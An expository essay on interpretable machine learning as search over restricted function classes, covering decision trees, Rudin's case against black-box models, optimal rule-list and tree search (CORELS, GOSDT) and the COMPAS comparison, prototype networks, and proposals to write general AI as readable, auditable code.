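# Searching for interpretable functions instead of training neural networks

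## Learning as a search through a set of functions

Machine learning is the automatic search for a function that does a task well. The function takes an input, such as a loan application or a photograph, and returns an output, such as "approve" or "bicycle". The designer supplies a set of candidate functions, a way to score them, and a procedure for finding one with a good score, rather than writing the function by hand, which would require knowing exactly how to do the task. Today the candidates are mostly neural networks that differ only in the values of millions or billions of numbers, and the selected network is usually very hard to understand. The alternative is to search only among functions that people can understand, such as small decision trees, formulas, or programs built from parts that can be checked separately.

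Noughts and crosses is a simple example of learning as search. Cotra points out in *Supplement to “Why AI alignment could be hard”* that a poor player could still list every possible strategy, play them all against each other and keep the one that wins most often. The player only needs to know that a strategy takes the moves so far as input and returns a legal next move. This is the template, and the set of all strategies that fit it is the function class, written F. A function's score is its loss, written L, a number that measures how badly it does on the task. For a task with right and wrong answers, the simplest loss is the number of wrong answers.

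Most learning methods fit one general form:

minimise L(f) + λC(f) over all f in F

Here C(f) is a complexity penalty, such as the number of questions in a tree or symbols in a formula, and λ sets how much extra loss the designer will accept for a simpler function. In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) formulate the search for interpretable models this way, but also allow hard constraints alongside the penalty. They treat the choice of F, such as the decision to use a tree, as one of those constraints.

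### What a class can and cannot express

Exclusive-or is the standard small example of how much the choice of F matters. The input is two bits, x₁ and x₂, and the correct output is 1 when exactly one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. There are only four possible inputs, so a reader can check everything by hand.

A decision tree is a flowchart of questions about the input, with an output at the end of each branch. The first trees to consider have only one question. If the question is whether x₁ is 1, each branch receives two of the four inputs, one that needs the output 0 and one that needs 1. The tree is therefore right on 2 of the 4 inputs, whatever outputs the designer chooses. The same is true if the question is about x₂.

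A linear threshold rule multiplies each bit by a weight, adds the results, and outputs 1 if the sum is at least a threshold t. With both weights and t set to 1, the rule is correct on every input except (1,1). No other setting does better. Each weight must be at least t for the rule to output 1 on (1,0) and (0,1), and t must be above zero for it to output 0 on (0,0). The sum on (1,1) is then at least 2t, which is more than t, so the rule outputs 1 instead of the correct 0.

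A two-level tree that tests x₁ at the top and x₂ on both branches has a separate leaf for each of the four inputs and is correct on all of them.

| Function class | Behaviours it covers, out of 16 | Best result on exclusive-or |
|---|---|---|
| One-question trees | 6 | 2 of 4 |
| Linear threshold rules | 14 | 3 of 4 |
| Two-level trees | 16 | 4 of 4 |

The middle column shows expressiveness, the number of different input-output behaviours a class can represent. With two input bits there are 16 possible behaviours, and linear threshold rules can represent all of them except exclusive-or and its opposite. With four bits there are 65,536, of which linear threshold rules can represent only 1,882.

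All of this is true before any data are collected. A linear threshold rule cannot exceed 75% accuracy on exclusive-or, even with a million examples spread evenly over the four inputs. The textbook chapter *Deep Feedforward Networks* fits a linear formula to the same four points by least squares, and the best fit outputs 0.5 for every input.

A penalty, like the choice of class, can keep the search from returning the right function. Let L count errors on the four inputs and C count questions. A tree with no questions is a constant and makes two errors, for a total of 2. The full two-level tree has three questions and no errors, for a total of 3λ. (A tree with two questions makes one error and never has the lowest total.) If λ is below 2/3, the search returns exclusive-or. Above 2/3, it returns the constant, even though F contains exclusive-or.

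A narrow class can also help. In *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, Marton (2026) compares a tree and a neural network on simulated credit data in which one feature, whether the customer already has a loan, is always 0 or 1. The tree splits that feature once, at 0.5, while the network's boundary varies between 0 and 1, where there are no customers. A model's built-in preference for some functions over others is called its inductive bias, and here the tree's suits the data. *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (2020) treats interpretability in general as a constraint on learning, which leaves open how much the constraint reduces accuracy.

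### Searching with and without a slope

A neural network is one fixed formula with blanks in it. Each layer forms weighted sums of its inputs, applies a simple nonlinear function (a common one replaces negative sums with zero), and hands the results to the next layer. The weights are the blanks. For exclusive-or, two such units in the middle are enough, and *Deep Feedforward Networks* gives weights that turn the whole network into

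f(x₁, x₂) = max(0, x₁ + x₂) − 2 · max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

The left-hand term counts the ones. The right-hand term takes away 2 when both bits are 1.

Gradient descent chooses the weights. For each weight, the computer calculates how quickly the loss would change if that weight rose slightly while the others stayed fixed. The list of these rates is the gradient. The method then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. Cotra compares this to trying every direction at once; testing random changes one by one takes too much computation with billions of weights. The result need not look like the tidy formula above. According to the textbook chapter, gradient descent would usually not find weights that clean, even for exclusive-or.

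Trees, formulas and programs have no such slope. A question about a customer's age can't be turned into one about their balance in small steps. The cut-off inside a question is a number, but it gives no slope either, because moving it from 10,354 to 10,355 changes no output unless some customer's balance lies in between, and then the error count jumps. In *A Moving-Horizon Approximate Branch-and-Reduce Method for Deep Classification Trees*, Zou, Mao and colleagues (2026) therefore need to try only one cut-off between each pair of neighbouring values in the data. Programs are harder to search. *Latent Heuristic Search* (2026) takes as its class all valid programs, in a fixed language, that implement a rule of thumb for a given routing or packing problem. A program can be scored only by running it on a set of benchmark cases, and the score has no gradient with respect to the program's text.

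Some programs, like neural networks, can be trained by gradient descent. *Compile Once, Differentiate Everywhere* (2026) describes experiments on programs whose structure is fixed and which lack only some numerical constants. Gradient descent converged in every run. An evolution strategy, which varies the constants at random and favours the better variants, converged in 27 of 60 runs. Where the loss was flat with sudden jumps, gradient descent failed too. The hard part of discrete search is choosing the structure: which question to ask, which operation to apply, and which modules to call in what order.

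The number of possible trees grows exponentially with depth, and finding the best one is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Exact methods for optimal decision trees exist, but most practitioners use a greedy shortcut, which chooses the single question that most improves the score now, fixes it, and repeats the process on each branch. This shortcut fails on exclusive-or. A constant is wrong on half the inputs, and a tree that asks about either bit alone is still wrong on half, so neither question improves the score. Zou and colleagues add irrelevant random bits to the example. In a finite sample, one of those bits will usually correlate slightly with the right output by chance, and the greedy method then splits on that bit. A search that looks two questions ahead finds the answer.

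Greedy search does worse as the number of irrelevant bits grows. *Top-down induction of decision trees* (2019) notes that a tree with four leaves computes the exclusive-or of two bits out of n, yet a greedy method guided by correlation may build a tree with size on the order of 2ⁿ before it beats guessing. Tan, Klusowski and Balasubramanian (2024), in *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs for Recursive Adaptive Partitioning Estimators*, proved a matching result about data. With d bits, greedy trees need a number of examples exponential in d, while exact minimisation over trees needs a number that grows only with the logarithm of d. Both methods use the same class of trees, so the gap comes from the search. Gradient descent on a small network falls in between. Glasgow (2023), in *SGD Finds then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, proved that it learns exclusive-or from about d examples,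 up to logarithmic factors.

These results concern a difficult kind of function, in which several inputs matter jointly and none gives a signal alone. If the bits are coded as +1 and −1, greedy trees work well on functions such as x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, where the simple terms lead the search to the complicated one. Tan and colleagues show that for typical functions of this type, a number of examples logarithmic in d is enough. Exact search can need fewer examples but more computation. A laptop can quickly check all 499,500 pairs among 1,000 bits, but there are about 2.6 × 10²³ sets of ten, too many to check.

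### What "interpretable" means

People who restrict the class of functions to get an interpretable model may want different things. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) distinguishes three of them.

A person can run some models by hand, working through every calculation for an input in reasonable time. Small trees and short formulas allow this, but it gets harder as models grow. A large tree can be too big to read in full even when each prediction is short enough to follow. For example, a full tree twenty questions deep has over a million leaves, but any single prediction takes twenty steps.

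Alternatively, each part of the model may have a stated meaning, such as a node that reads "diastolic blood pressure over 150". This requires inputs that are themselves meaningful, and a part's meaning can be less stable than it appears. In Lipton's example, a linear model of flu risk can give vaccination a positive or negative weight, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

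Someone may also understand the algorithm as a whole, but sources disagree about which algorithm this means. Lipton means the learning algorithm, and asks whether anyone can prove that it will settle on a single solution. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) instead refer to the procedure that leads from input to output. The 2020 paper's example is a method that finds the most similar past case and copies its label. Anyone can understand that rule, even when there are ten million past cases, too many to search by hand.

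A model can be interpretable in one of the three senses but not another, so a claim that trees are interpretable and networks are not must specify their size. Lipton notes that a deep tree or an unwieldy list of rules may be less transparent than a compact network. The two-unit network for exclusive-or is easy to run by hand, and both its units have a meaning. In all three senses, a person can work out from the model itself how it reaches its outputs.

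The usual alternative, post-hoc interpretation, is to leave the model's form unrestricted and try to explain the model after training, for example with a map of the pixels that most affected a decision, a description in words, or a set of similar cases. According to Lipton, such explanations can be informative without showing how the model works.

### Two ways to restrict the class

Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018), in *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, distinguish two ways to get a model that is easy to explain from the start. A designer can declare a whole class of models interpretable, such as decision trees, and search only within it, or keep a wider class and optimise a measurable stand-in for interpretability, such as small size or sparsity (the use of few inputs). In the general form above, the first choice determines F and the second determines C. *The Secrets of Machine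 Learning* (2019) also gives a hybrid, which minimises the loss alone, but only over functions whose penalty stays below a fixed limit.

Declaring the class of functions at least guarantees the form of the result. A penalty on complexity guarantees less, because the search can always accept a little more complexity in exchange for a lower loss. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) acknowledges that its own constraints encourage the wanted property but don't ensure it when they are added to the loss as weighted penalties.

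Stand-ins for interpretability may also measure the wrong thing. Lage and colleagues compared four of them, including the number of nodes in a tree and the average length of a path through it, and found that the best model by one measure could rank far down by another. When they timed people predicting a model's output, the measure that seemed to matter varied with the dataset. They also cite a case in which doctors preferred longer trees to shorter ones. Rudin and colleagues favour sparse models for tables of data but do not equate sparsity with interpretability. They ask whether anyone would find an image classifier interpretable because it used only a few pixels.

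### Four views and four questions

Rudin and colleagues argue that high-stakes decisions, such as those in medicine or criminal justice, call for models that people can read, and that such models need not be less accurate. More ambitious proposals are to write general AI as readable code, or to build a learner that outputs the shortest readable model of the world. Sceptics reply that opacity comes from the task rather than the form of the model, so a function that can recognise a cat will be complicated in any notation.

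The disagreement is about four questions. How much accuracy do we lose by restricting the class of functions? Can any search find the good functions in that class in reasonable time, either directly or by converting a trained network? Does a program that people can follow at a hundred lines stay understandable at a million? Can the restriction make a system safe by construction, so that everything the method can produce meets a stated safety specification?

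## The view that serious decisions call for interpretable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that courts, hospitals and lenders should use models that people can read instead of black boxes. A model is a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to follow or if its owner keeps it secret. Rudin says that explaining a black box after training is not good enough when a wrong prediction can do serious harm, and that a black box is usually unnecessary because an interpretable model can be just as accurate.

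### Explanations that disagree with the model

Rudin objects to explaining a model with a second, simpler model that imitates it. The simpler model must sometimes disagree with the original, because if the two matched on every input, people could use the simpler one instead. If they agree on 90% of cases, the explanation is wrong in the other 10%, and nobody knows which cases those are.

An imitation can also match a model's predictions while relying on different features. Suppose a model predicts re-arrest from age and criminal record alone. Both correlate with race in the available data, so an imitation that uses race might copy the predictions closely. The explanation given to a defendant would then be "you will be arrested because you are black", although the original model never used race. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake with COMPAS, a proprietary score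 that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores, with race as one of the inputs, and concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race.

Other explanations, such as pixel maps (also called saliency maps), leave out too much because they show which parts of an image the network used but not how it used them. In one of Rudin's examples, a photograph of a dog gets almost the same map for "Siberian husky" as for "transverse flute".

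Her argument does not rule out an exact explanation of how a network works. But by her reasoning, an exact explanation that people could follow would itself be an interpretable model, so the network would be unnecessary.

She also raises some practical problems. COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current charge. If the formula were public, a judge could see this omission at once and correct for it. COMPAS also needs more than 130 inputs. If clerks mistype 1% of entries independently, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error.

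### How often a black box is needed

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy must fall as interpretability rises. For tabular data with meaningful columns, she finds little difference in performance between complicated and simple methods once analysts have prepared the data well. On a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team gained much more by reading the models and finding errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data arose. In a 2018 credit-scoring contest, the organisers asked entrants to build a black box and then explain it, but interpretable models did equally well.

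She has not yet come across a high-stakes problem that needs a complete black box, but accepts that one could exist. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* similarly says it is unclear whether a black box is ever necessary for high-stakes decisions. This evidence comes mostly from fields she has worked in, including healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance.

Rudin suggests two possible rules for regulators. The stricter rule would forbid black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. The weaker rule would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Under either rule, someone has to find a good interpretable model or show that there is none.

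### Rashomon sets

The reason to expect such a model is that a dataset rarely singles out one best function. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which four characters describe the same crimes differently. The Rashomon set of a class F contains all functions in F with nearly the lowest loss:

all f in F with L(f) ≤ L(f̂) + θ

Here f̂ is the function in F with the lowest loss on the training data, and θ is a small tolerance. If the best function is wrong on 15% of examples and θ is 0.01, the set contains every function that is wrong on at most 16%.

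Rudin argues that when this set is large and varied, some of its members probably behave much like simpler functions, which are then in the set too. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019) prove a version of this in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, where the simple class is drawn at random from a larger one. If 1% of the large class is nearly optimal, the probability that 500 random draws miss all the good functions is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. For a large class of 100,000 functions, of which 1% are good, they calculate that a simple class of 526 has at least a 99% chance of containing a function about as good as the best in the large class. If only 0.1% are good, the simple class needs 5,156 functions.

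Nobody chooses small trees at random, and Semenova and colleagues call the assumption of random choice artificial. They argue that simple functions may still be spread fairly evenly through the larger class. They also show that the assumption is unnecessary if the loss is smooth and every function in the large class has a close neighbour in the simple one.

The 1% figure is a bigger problem. Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026), in *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS*, cite measurements in which even large Rashomon sets make up only about 10⁻³⁷ per cent of the class. At that rate, a randomly drawn simple class would need more than 10³⁹ functions to be likely to contain one from the Rashomon set. Random drawing therefore cannot explain why simple models do well on real data. If they do, it is because simple functions are more likely than random ones to be in the Rashomon set.

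Experiments support this view more directly. Semenova and colleagues fitted trees of growing depth and polynomials of growing degree to 52 datasets. Every time, the lowest loss fell at first as the class of functions grew, then levelled off. As it levelled off, the share of good functions in the class started to shrink. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) links good results from simple models to noise in the data. Re-arrest is noisy in this sense because two people with identical records can go on to do different things.

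Running several very different standard algorithms on a dataset is also an easy test. If they perform about equally well, the Rashomon set is probably large, and searching it for a simple model is worth the effort.

When many different trees are equally accurate, a small change in the data can produce a completely different tree. Critics call this instability a weakness. Rudin considers it an advantage because an expert can choose among the equally accurate trees, though she notes that some researchers in the field disagree.

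### Exact search and its certificate

The greedy method may miss a good small tree, so when a greedy tree performs badly, nobody can tell whether the class was too narrow or the search too weak. Exact search removes this doubt by proving that no function in the class has a better score than the one it found.

*Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, 2017) introduced CORELS, a program that does this for rule lists, which are chains of "if … then … else if …" statements. *Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* (Lin, Zhong and colleagues, 2020) introduced GOSDT, which does it for trees. Rudin co-authored both papers. Both programs use the general objective from the previous section, where L is the fraction of training examples the model gets wrong and C is the number of rules or leaves.

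Take 1,000 examples and λ = 0.01, so that one leaf costs as much as ten errors.

| Tree | Errors | Leaves | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small tree | 150 | 4 | 0.15 + 0.04 = 0.19 |
| Large tree | 120 | 10 | 0.12 + 0.10 = 0.22 |
| Partial tree | 170 in its fixed leaves | 3 fixed | at least 0.17 + 0.03 = 0.20 |

The small tree scores better. The large one makes 30 fewer errors, but its six extra leaves add a penalty equal to 60 errors. If λ were below 0.005, the large tree would score better.

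The search builds trees piece by piece. In a partial tree, some leaves are fixed, meaning the search will not split them again, and the rest are open. The search branches by trying the possible next steps for each partial tree and putting the results in a queue.

Before extending a partial tree, the search calculates a lower bound, a score that no completion of the tree can beat. The errors in fixed leaves and the penalty for those leaves are permanent, so the partial tree in the table can never score below 0.20, even if the rest of it makes no errors. (The rest needs at least one more leaf, so the score will actually be at least 0.21.) Because a complete tree with a score of 0.19 is already known, the search discards the partial tree and every tree that could grow from it without examining them.

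CORELS narrows the search in other ways too. If a partial list has a bound of 0.185, CORELS can discard all longer lists that begin with it, because their objective values will be at least 0.195. It can also reject any rule that decides fewer than 10 of the 1,000 examples, because such a rule cannot reduce the error enough to offset the penalty for adding it. When two partial lists contain the same rules in a different order, it needs to keep only the better one. If some people have identical data but different outcomes, every model will be wrong about the minority among them, so the search can add those errors to the bound in advance.

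When the queue is empty, the search has either scored or ruled out every list, which provides the certificate of optimality. The certificate applies only to the training set, λ and set of candidate conditions used, and doesn't guarantee how the list will perform on new data. Most of the running time goes into the proof. On New York police stops, with 46 candidate conditions and λ = 0.01, CORELS found the best list in 0.008 seconds but took 70 seconds to prove it was the best. With λ = 0.0025, which allows longer lists, the whole run took about 27 minutes.

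Trees are harder because there are about 8.4 × 10¹⁸ of them with a depth of four and only 20 yes-or-no features. GOSDT breaks the problem into subproblems, each of which is the set of examples that reach some point in a tree. For every subproblem, it keeps a lower bound and an upper bound, which is a score it can already achieve. Suppose 400 of the 1,000 examples reach a point and 60 of them belong to the minority class. A single leaf there makes 60 errors, so the upper bound is 0.06 + 0.01 = 0.07.

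GOSDT adds the bounds of a question's two branches to get the bounds for the question. If one question has an upper bound of 0.19 and another has a lower bound of 0.20, GOSDT drops the second without solving either exactly. Different sequences of questions often lead to the same set of examples, and GOSDT solves that set only once. The tree is optimal when the upper and lower bounds at the top of the tree are equal. If the user stops early, the difference between them shows how much better the best tree could be than the one found so far.

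On a standard test problem called Monk 2, Rudin and colleagues show a greedy tree with 16 leaves and a GOSDT tree with 9. In 2021 they estimated that such methods could handle thousands of examples and tens of yes-or-no features in about ten minutes. Numerical columns add a lot of computation because every possible cut-off becomes a separate feature. One common shortcut skips cut-offs between neighbouring examples of the same class. Lin and colleagues constructed a dataset on which this shortcut lowers the best possible training accuracy from 93.5% to 92.2%.

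### Faster methods since 2025

Some newer methods are faster but give a weaker guarantee of optimality. Babbar, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second*, use exact search near the top of the tree and greedy search near the leaves, where a poor choice affects few examples. Their method is over 100 times faster than exact search and loses almost no accuracy. It guarantees only that no tree with greedy lower levels scores better.

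Researchers disagree about how much exact search helps. Babbar and colleagues cite studies in which optimal trees beat greedy ones by one or two percentage points on average, and by as many as ten on some datasets. *What Do Differentiable Rule Learners Need?* (2026) notes that greedy results often turn out to be optimal or close to it when the optimum is computed, and predicts that better search will have trouble beating them consistently. Both can be right, since the average gain is small, but without a certificate or a bound a user cannot know whether a particular dataset is an exception. According to *Anytime Optimal Decision Tree Learning with Continuous Features* (2026), exact methods that run out of time typically return an incomplete or lopsided tree, which can be worse than a greedy one.

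Other programs look for the whole Rashomon set. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) lists near-optimal trees in order of score, starting with the best. PRAXIS, by Heile and colleagues, runs a quick method after each question and drops the question if the resulting score is too poor. It can miss a good tree when the quick method does badly, but in tests it regularly recovered almost the full set, with far less time and memory than earlier programs. A user can then search the set for a tree that is also fair, or that avoids a feature the user distrusts. *Falling Trees* (2026) extends search with bounds to another class of trees, designed to rank cases by risk.

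Exact methods can also produce scoring tables like those doctors use. The program RiskSLIM searches for whole-number points between −10 and 10, with a penalty for each item in the table. Rudin shows one such table for the risk of re-arrest within three years. Four items each add a point, and being 40 or older at release subtracts one. Totals from −1 to 4 correspond to risks from 11.9% to 95.3%.

### The comparison with COMPAS

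The best-known test of these methods uses ProPublica's records of people in Broward County, Florida, who received a COMPAS score before trial in 2013 and 2014. The task is to predict who will face a new criminal charge within two years. Angelino and colleagues used the 6,907 complete records and 13 yes-or-no features, from which they formed about 122 candidate conditions. They set λ to 0.005 and repeated the experiment ten times, each time holding back a different tenth of the records for testing.

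In seven of the ten runs, CORELS returned these rules or an equivalent reordering:

- if the person is 18 to 20 and male, predict re-arrest;
- else if the person is 21 or 22 and has two or three prior offences, predict re-arrest;
- else if the person has more than three prior offences, predict re-arrest;
- else predict no re-arrest.

The other three runs added a rule for people aged 23 to 25 with two or three prior offences. On the records held back for testing, the lists were right 66.5% of the time on average and COMPAS 66.0%. The results varied by almost two points from run to run, so the half-point difference is too small to favour either. An even shorter list, which used only age and prior offences, did about as well.

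Neither figure is high, since about 46% of the people in the data were charged again and a model that always predicts "no" is right about 54% of the time. Angelino and colleagues had to turn the COMPAS score, which runs from 1 to 10, into a yes or no, and counted 5 and above as a yes. So their result does not show whether the full scale ranks people better than the rules do.

The tie between CORELS and COMPAS is evidence against secrecy and long questionnaires rather than complexity. Experts designed COMPAS from surveys, without machine learning, and Rudin thinks it would be interpretable if its owner published it. The evidence against complicated models comes from eight other algorithms that Angelino and colleagues ran in the same experiment, including random forests (which combine the predictions of many decision trees) and support vector machines. None differed significantly from CORELS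 in accuracy.

A readable model can still be unfair. Both COMPAS and the rule lists wrongly predicted re-arrest more often for black defendants than for white ones. The likely reason is easy to see for the rule lists. They use age and prior offences, and the black defendants in the data were on average younger and had more recorded crimes (4.4 against 2.6). When Angelino and colleagues let CORELS use race as a feature, no optimal list included it. They leave open whether their lists are fair and claim only that people can debate the question more easily when they can see the rules.

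### Images, sound and text

Interpretable models work in these cases because inputs such as "age" and "prior offences" already mean something. Rudin accepts that individual pixels do not, and that the choice of algorithm matters more for images and speech than for most tabular data.

Rudin replies that interpretability should mean something different for images. A birdwatcher explains an identification by pointing to the head or the throat and saying that it looks like that of a particular species. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, built a network called ProtoPNet that works similarly. Its early layers turn the image into a grid of vectors, one for each patch. The network also stores prototypes, which are vectors of the same kind, each tied to a patch of a real training image. For a new image, it measures the distance from each prototype to every patch and converts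 the distances into similarity scores. A weighted sum of these scores for each class determines the answer. Rudin shows a photograph that the network labels a clay-coloured sparrow because its head, throat and feathers resemble stored examples.

The network calculates its prediction from these similarities, so they cannot differ from what it computes as a separate explanation can. Chen and colleagues report that ProtoPNet was about as accurate as the same network without prototypes, and several ProtoPNets combined came close to the accuracy of some of the best image models of the time. Researchers have since built prototype networks for medical diagnosis, text and time series.

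However, the restriction covers only the end of the network. An ordinary deep network still produces the vectors, and two patches count as "similar" when their vectors are close together. A person can see that the model matched two patches but may not see why. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) offers a method for explaining the prototypes after training, which brings back the kind of explanation that Rudin wanted to avoid.

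Later tests confirm the problem. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) found that ProtoPNet's prototypes mostly captured low-level image features rather than parts such as a head or a wing, and that one prototype often mixed several concepts. A later design, PIPNet, did best. According to *This Looks Distinctly Like That* (2026), many prototypes also land on the same region of the image, because the reward for accuracy outweighs the penalties meant to keep them apart. It proposes building the separation into the model's form instead.

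Some of these faults have partial remedies. *This Looks Like Those* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) shows several patches for each prototype, so that a viewer can see that they share, say, a shade of blue, and reports comparable accuracy. A prototype may also capture a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data for an irrelevant reason. PIPNet can remove such a prototype by setting its weight to zero, according to *Deep Prototype Learning* (2026), a survey of medical imaging. The survey concludes that adding prototypes makes a network interpretable only if its designers also control how much of the image affects each patch vector and how the network measures similarity.

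## The view that general AI should be written as readable code

Rudin's rule lists and scoring tables take a minute to read. A program that could hold a conversation or run a household would be far longer, but length alone does not make a program unreadable. Programmers can work on systems with millions of lines because they build them from parts and describe each part as they go. Several writers propose the same approach for general AI, meaning AI that can do most of what people can.

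### Design and search

*Search versus design* (2020), by the AI safety writer Alex Flint, distinguishes engineering by search, as in machine learning, from engineering by design, in which the engineer learns how the available materials behave and builds up from them part by part. Search produces only the finished thing, which Flint calls the artefact, while design also produces a simple and accurate story about it.

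Flint calls a story "simple" if a human can easily grasp it, and "accurate" if people who treat the artefact as if it were as simple as the story will not be harmed or surprised. A user of the database program Postgres, for example, thinks of rows and tables and ignores which bits change in the computer's memory. Flint calls an artefact with such a story an abstraction layer.

A network that tells cats from dogs can also be described simply and accurately as taking in an image and giving out a label. That description is enough for using the network but does not explain how it works. Flint therefore calls an artefact comprehensible only if its parts are also comprehensible and only a limited amount of "glue" joins them at each level. A car meets this condition, unlike a human body. The limit on glue keeps a large system readable. If every part consists of ten smaller ones, a system with a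 million elementary parts has six levels, and a reader can get from the whole to any elementary part by understanding six joins of ten pieces each.

Flint describes design as a loop with two phases. In construction, a programmer writes whatever works, often as one long function. In factorisation, the programmer splits it into smaller functions and adds a line to each describing what it does. Without factorisation, code becomes so tangled that its own writers misuse it. But if programmers divide up the work before building anything, they get the divisions wrong, because nobody understands the problem yet.

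On this view, machine learning builds a working program without organising it to be readable. Most programs that run are tangled, and most settings of a network's weights presumably are too. Even if training started from a well-organised network, each gradient step would probably make it less organised, because the loss does not reward organisation. CORELS and GOSDT also search, but only among candidates in a readable form.

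Flint's main example is sorting a list of whole numbers in a setting where one mistake would kill people. The task is nearly ideal for training a network, because the engineer always knows the right answer and can generate unlimited examples. But every test set has a longest list and a largest number, and good test results don't show what the network does beyond them. With a written program, the engineer can instead reason about the code. Insertion sort takes the items one at a time and puts each in its place among those it has already sorted. If the first k items are in order before a step, the first k + 1 are in order after it, so the program works for lists of any length.

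Flint agrees with Rudin that explanations added after training are not good enough, but thinks Rudin asks for too much simplicity. Flint compares Rudin's models to a hammer, which people understand on sight. A 3D printer needs a manual, which Flint finds acceptable as long as engineers develop the two together. Flint also doubts that short models are always easy to understand. People find complicated social situations intuitive, while some short definitions in abstract algebra take a lot of training to understand. A better measure would be the length of the model's shortest description in concepts the reader already has. The penalty C in the general objective L(f) + λC(f) would then depend on the reader.

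The obstacle to designing AI by hand is that design is limited by the speed of human thought, while search improves as computers do. In 2020 nobody knew how to design a program that tells cats from dogs, though search had solved the problem. Flint proposed automating design so that it could use more computing power too, but admitted that nobody knew how and that factorisation was the most mysterious part. A search also needs its objective at the start, but while keeping a log of about five hours' work on a small script, Flint noticed that parts of the goal, such as the layout of the configuration file, became clear only during the work.

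### Mayer's argument from sorting

Johannes C. Mayer, another writer on AI safety, also starts with sorting. Quicksort picks one item, puts the smaller items before it and the larger ones after it, and then does the same to each group. Anyone who reads the code can work out many of its properties. Mayer is fairly sure that some program structured the same way would be a general AI. It would be enormously more complex, but built from components made of smaller components, down to short sets of instructions that each do one job. Researchers could then restrict themselves to algorithms that are as interpretable as possible, instead of accepting whatever gradient descent finds. This would give them, without extra work, the understanding that post-hoc interpretation tries to achieve. Mayer had talked to 20 to 40 people in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people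 intend, and none of them had brought up anything like this.

Sorting is a favourable case because one sentence defines the task completely, whereas nobody has such a definition of a cat. Mayer later proposed to deal with this by writing only the learner by hand. The learner would be plain code, ideally with no unlabelled numbers, and it would build a world-model, the part of the system that represents how its environment works. Mayer accepts that the world-model would be unreadable by default because of its size, but hopes that people who understand the learner could restrict what kinds of world-model it builds, much as a ban on jumping between distant lines makes a program easier to follow. Mayer does not yet know which restrictions would work.

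### Training by pull request

Segerie and Gédéon, working at the French Centre for AI Safety (CeSIA), propose in *Constructability* (2024) that language models write the code. In their method, each error leads to a pull request (a proposed code change that others review before it is accepted) instead of a small adjustment to all the weights. They describe their case as "armchair reasoning".

If a household robot broke a plate in a simulated kitchen, a language model would read the record of the failure and propose a change to the function that moves the arm. Other models and people would review the change, automatic tests would check that function on its own, and the simulation would run again. If the reviewers accepted the change, the version history would record it and the reason for it. Segerie and Gédéon cite the database program SQLite, which has 590 lines of tests for every line of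 code, as a standard for testing.

They expect that some steps, such as getting from pixels to simple shapes, will be too hard for plain code at first. For those steps they would use small neural networks, each trained for one narrow task on data so limited that the network is unlikely to learn anything more complicated.

The language model that writes all this code would be a powerful black box, so Segerie and Gédéon would keep it confined to a laboratory and let only the audited code leave. The finished program would not keep learning, unlike Voyager, a Minecraft agent that uses a language model to write new functions as it plays. Segerie and Gédéon would check the complete set of functions before release and delete unwanted ones such as "combat humans". The plan also needs an international agreement to keep powerful black boxes in laboratories. Critics question whether the audit could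 catch malicious code that looks innocent.

*Constructability* leaves open how far the method could go. In the discussion below it, the authors call it "very feasible" to build a collection of limited services, such as a robot with one function for the dishes and another for walking the dog. They call it "very hard" to take apart a large language model and rewrite it piece by piece with a lot of human guidance.

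### Whether modular systems can keep up

For Segerie and Gédéon, one central uncertainty is whether a system of separate, explainable modules can match densely connected networks such as the transformers behind current language models. They call this "non-connectionism scalability".

In a dense network, each unit can draw on thousands of others, so one piece of knowledge may be spread over many weights and each weight may serve many purposes. Modules pass each other much less information. A petal detector in a modular flower recogniser reports whether it found a petal, and perhaps where, so the rest of the program can't use anything else in that part of the photograph. If recognising flowers depends on combining many weak clues, the modular system will remain less accurate than the network, however well it is written.

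Segerie and Gédéon's first argument for optimism is that AI could supply the labour. IBM's Watson, which beat the champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, took about 15 people five years. Google's code took roughly 30,000 engineers 20 years, or 600,000 years of work. Segerie and Gédéon cite a forecast that the developer of a leading model in 2030 could run enough copies of it to do 1.8 million years of human work, three times what Google's code took. They acknowledge that writing a program to beat AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught player of Go and chess, might still be much harder than writing all of Google's code.

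Segerie and Gédéon also estimate how large a readable mind would be. Someone who learned one concept every minute for 20 years, without sleeping, would know about ten million. At ten lines of code each, that makes 100 million lines, about the size of Apple's macOS. The weak point is the assumption of ten lines per concept, since nobody has written a good definition of "petal" that short, and they used a neural network for it in their prototype. They have some evidence that expert knowledge can come in separate pieces, since researchers have extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters. But grandmasters can already recognise patterns on a board, and a program that used these concepts would need code to do that too.

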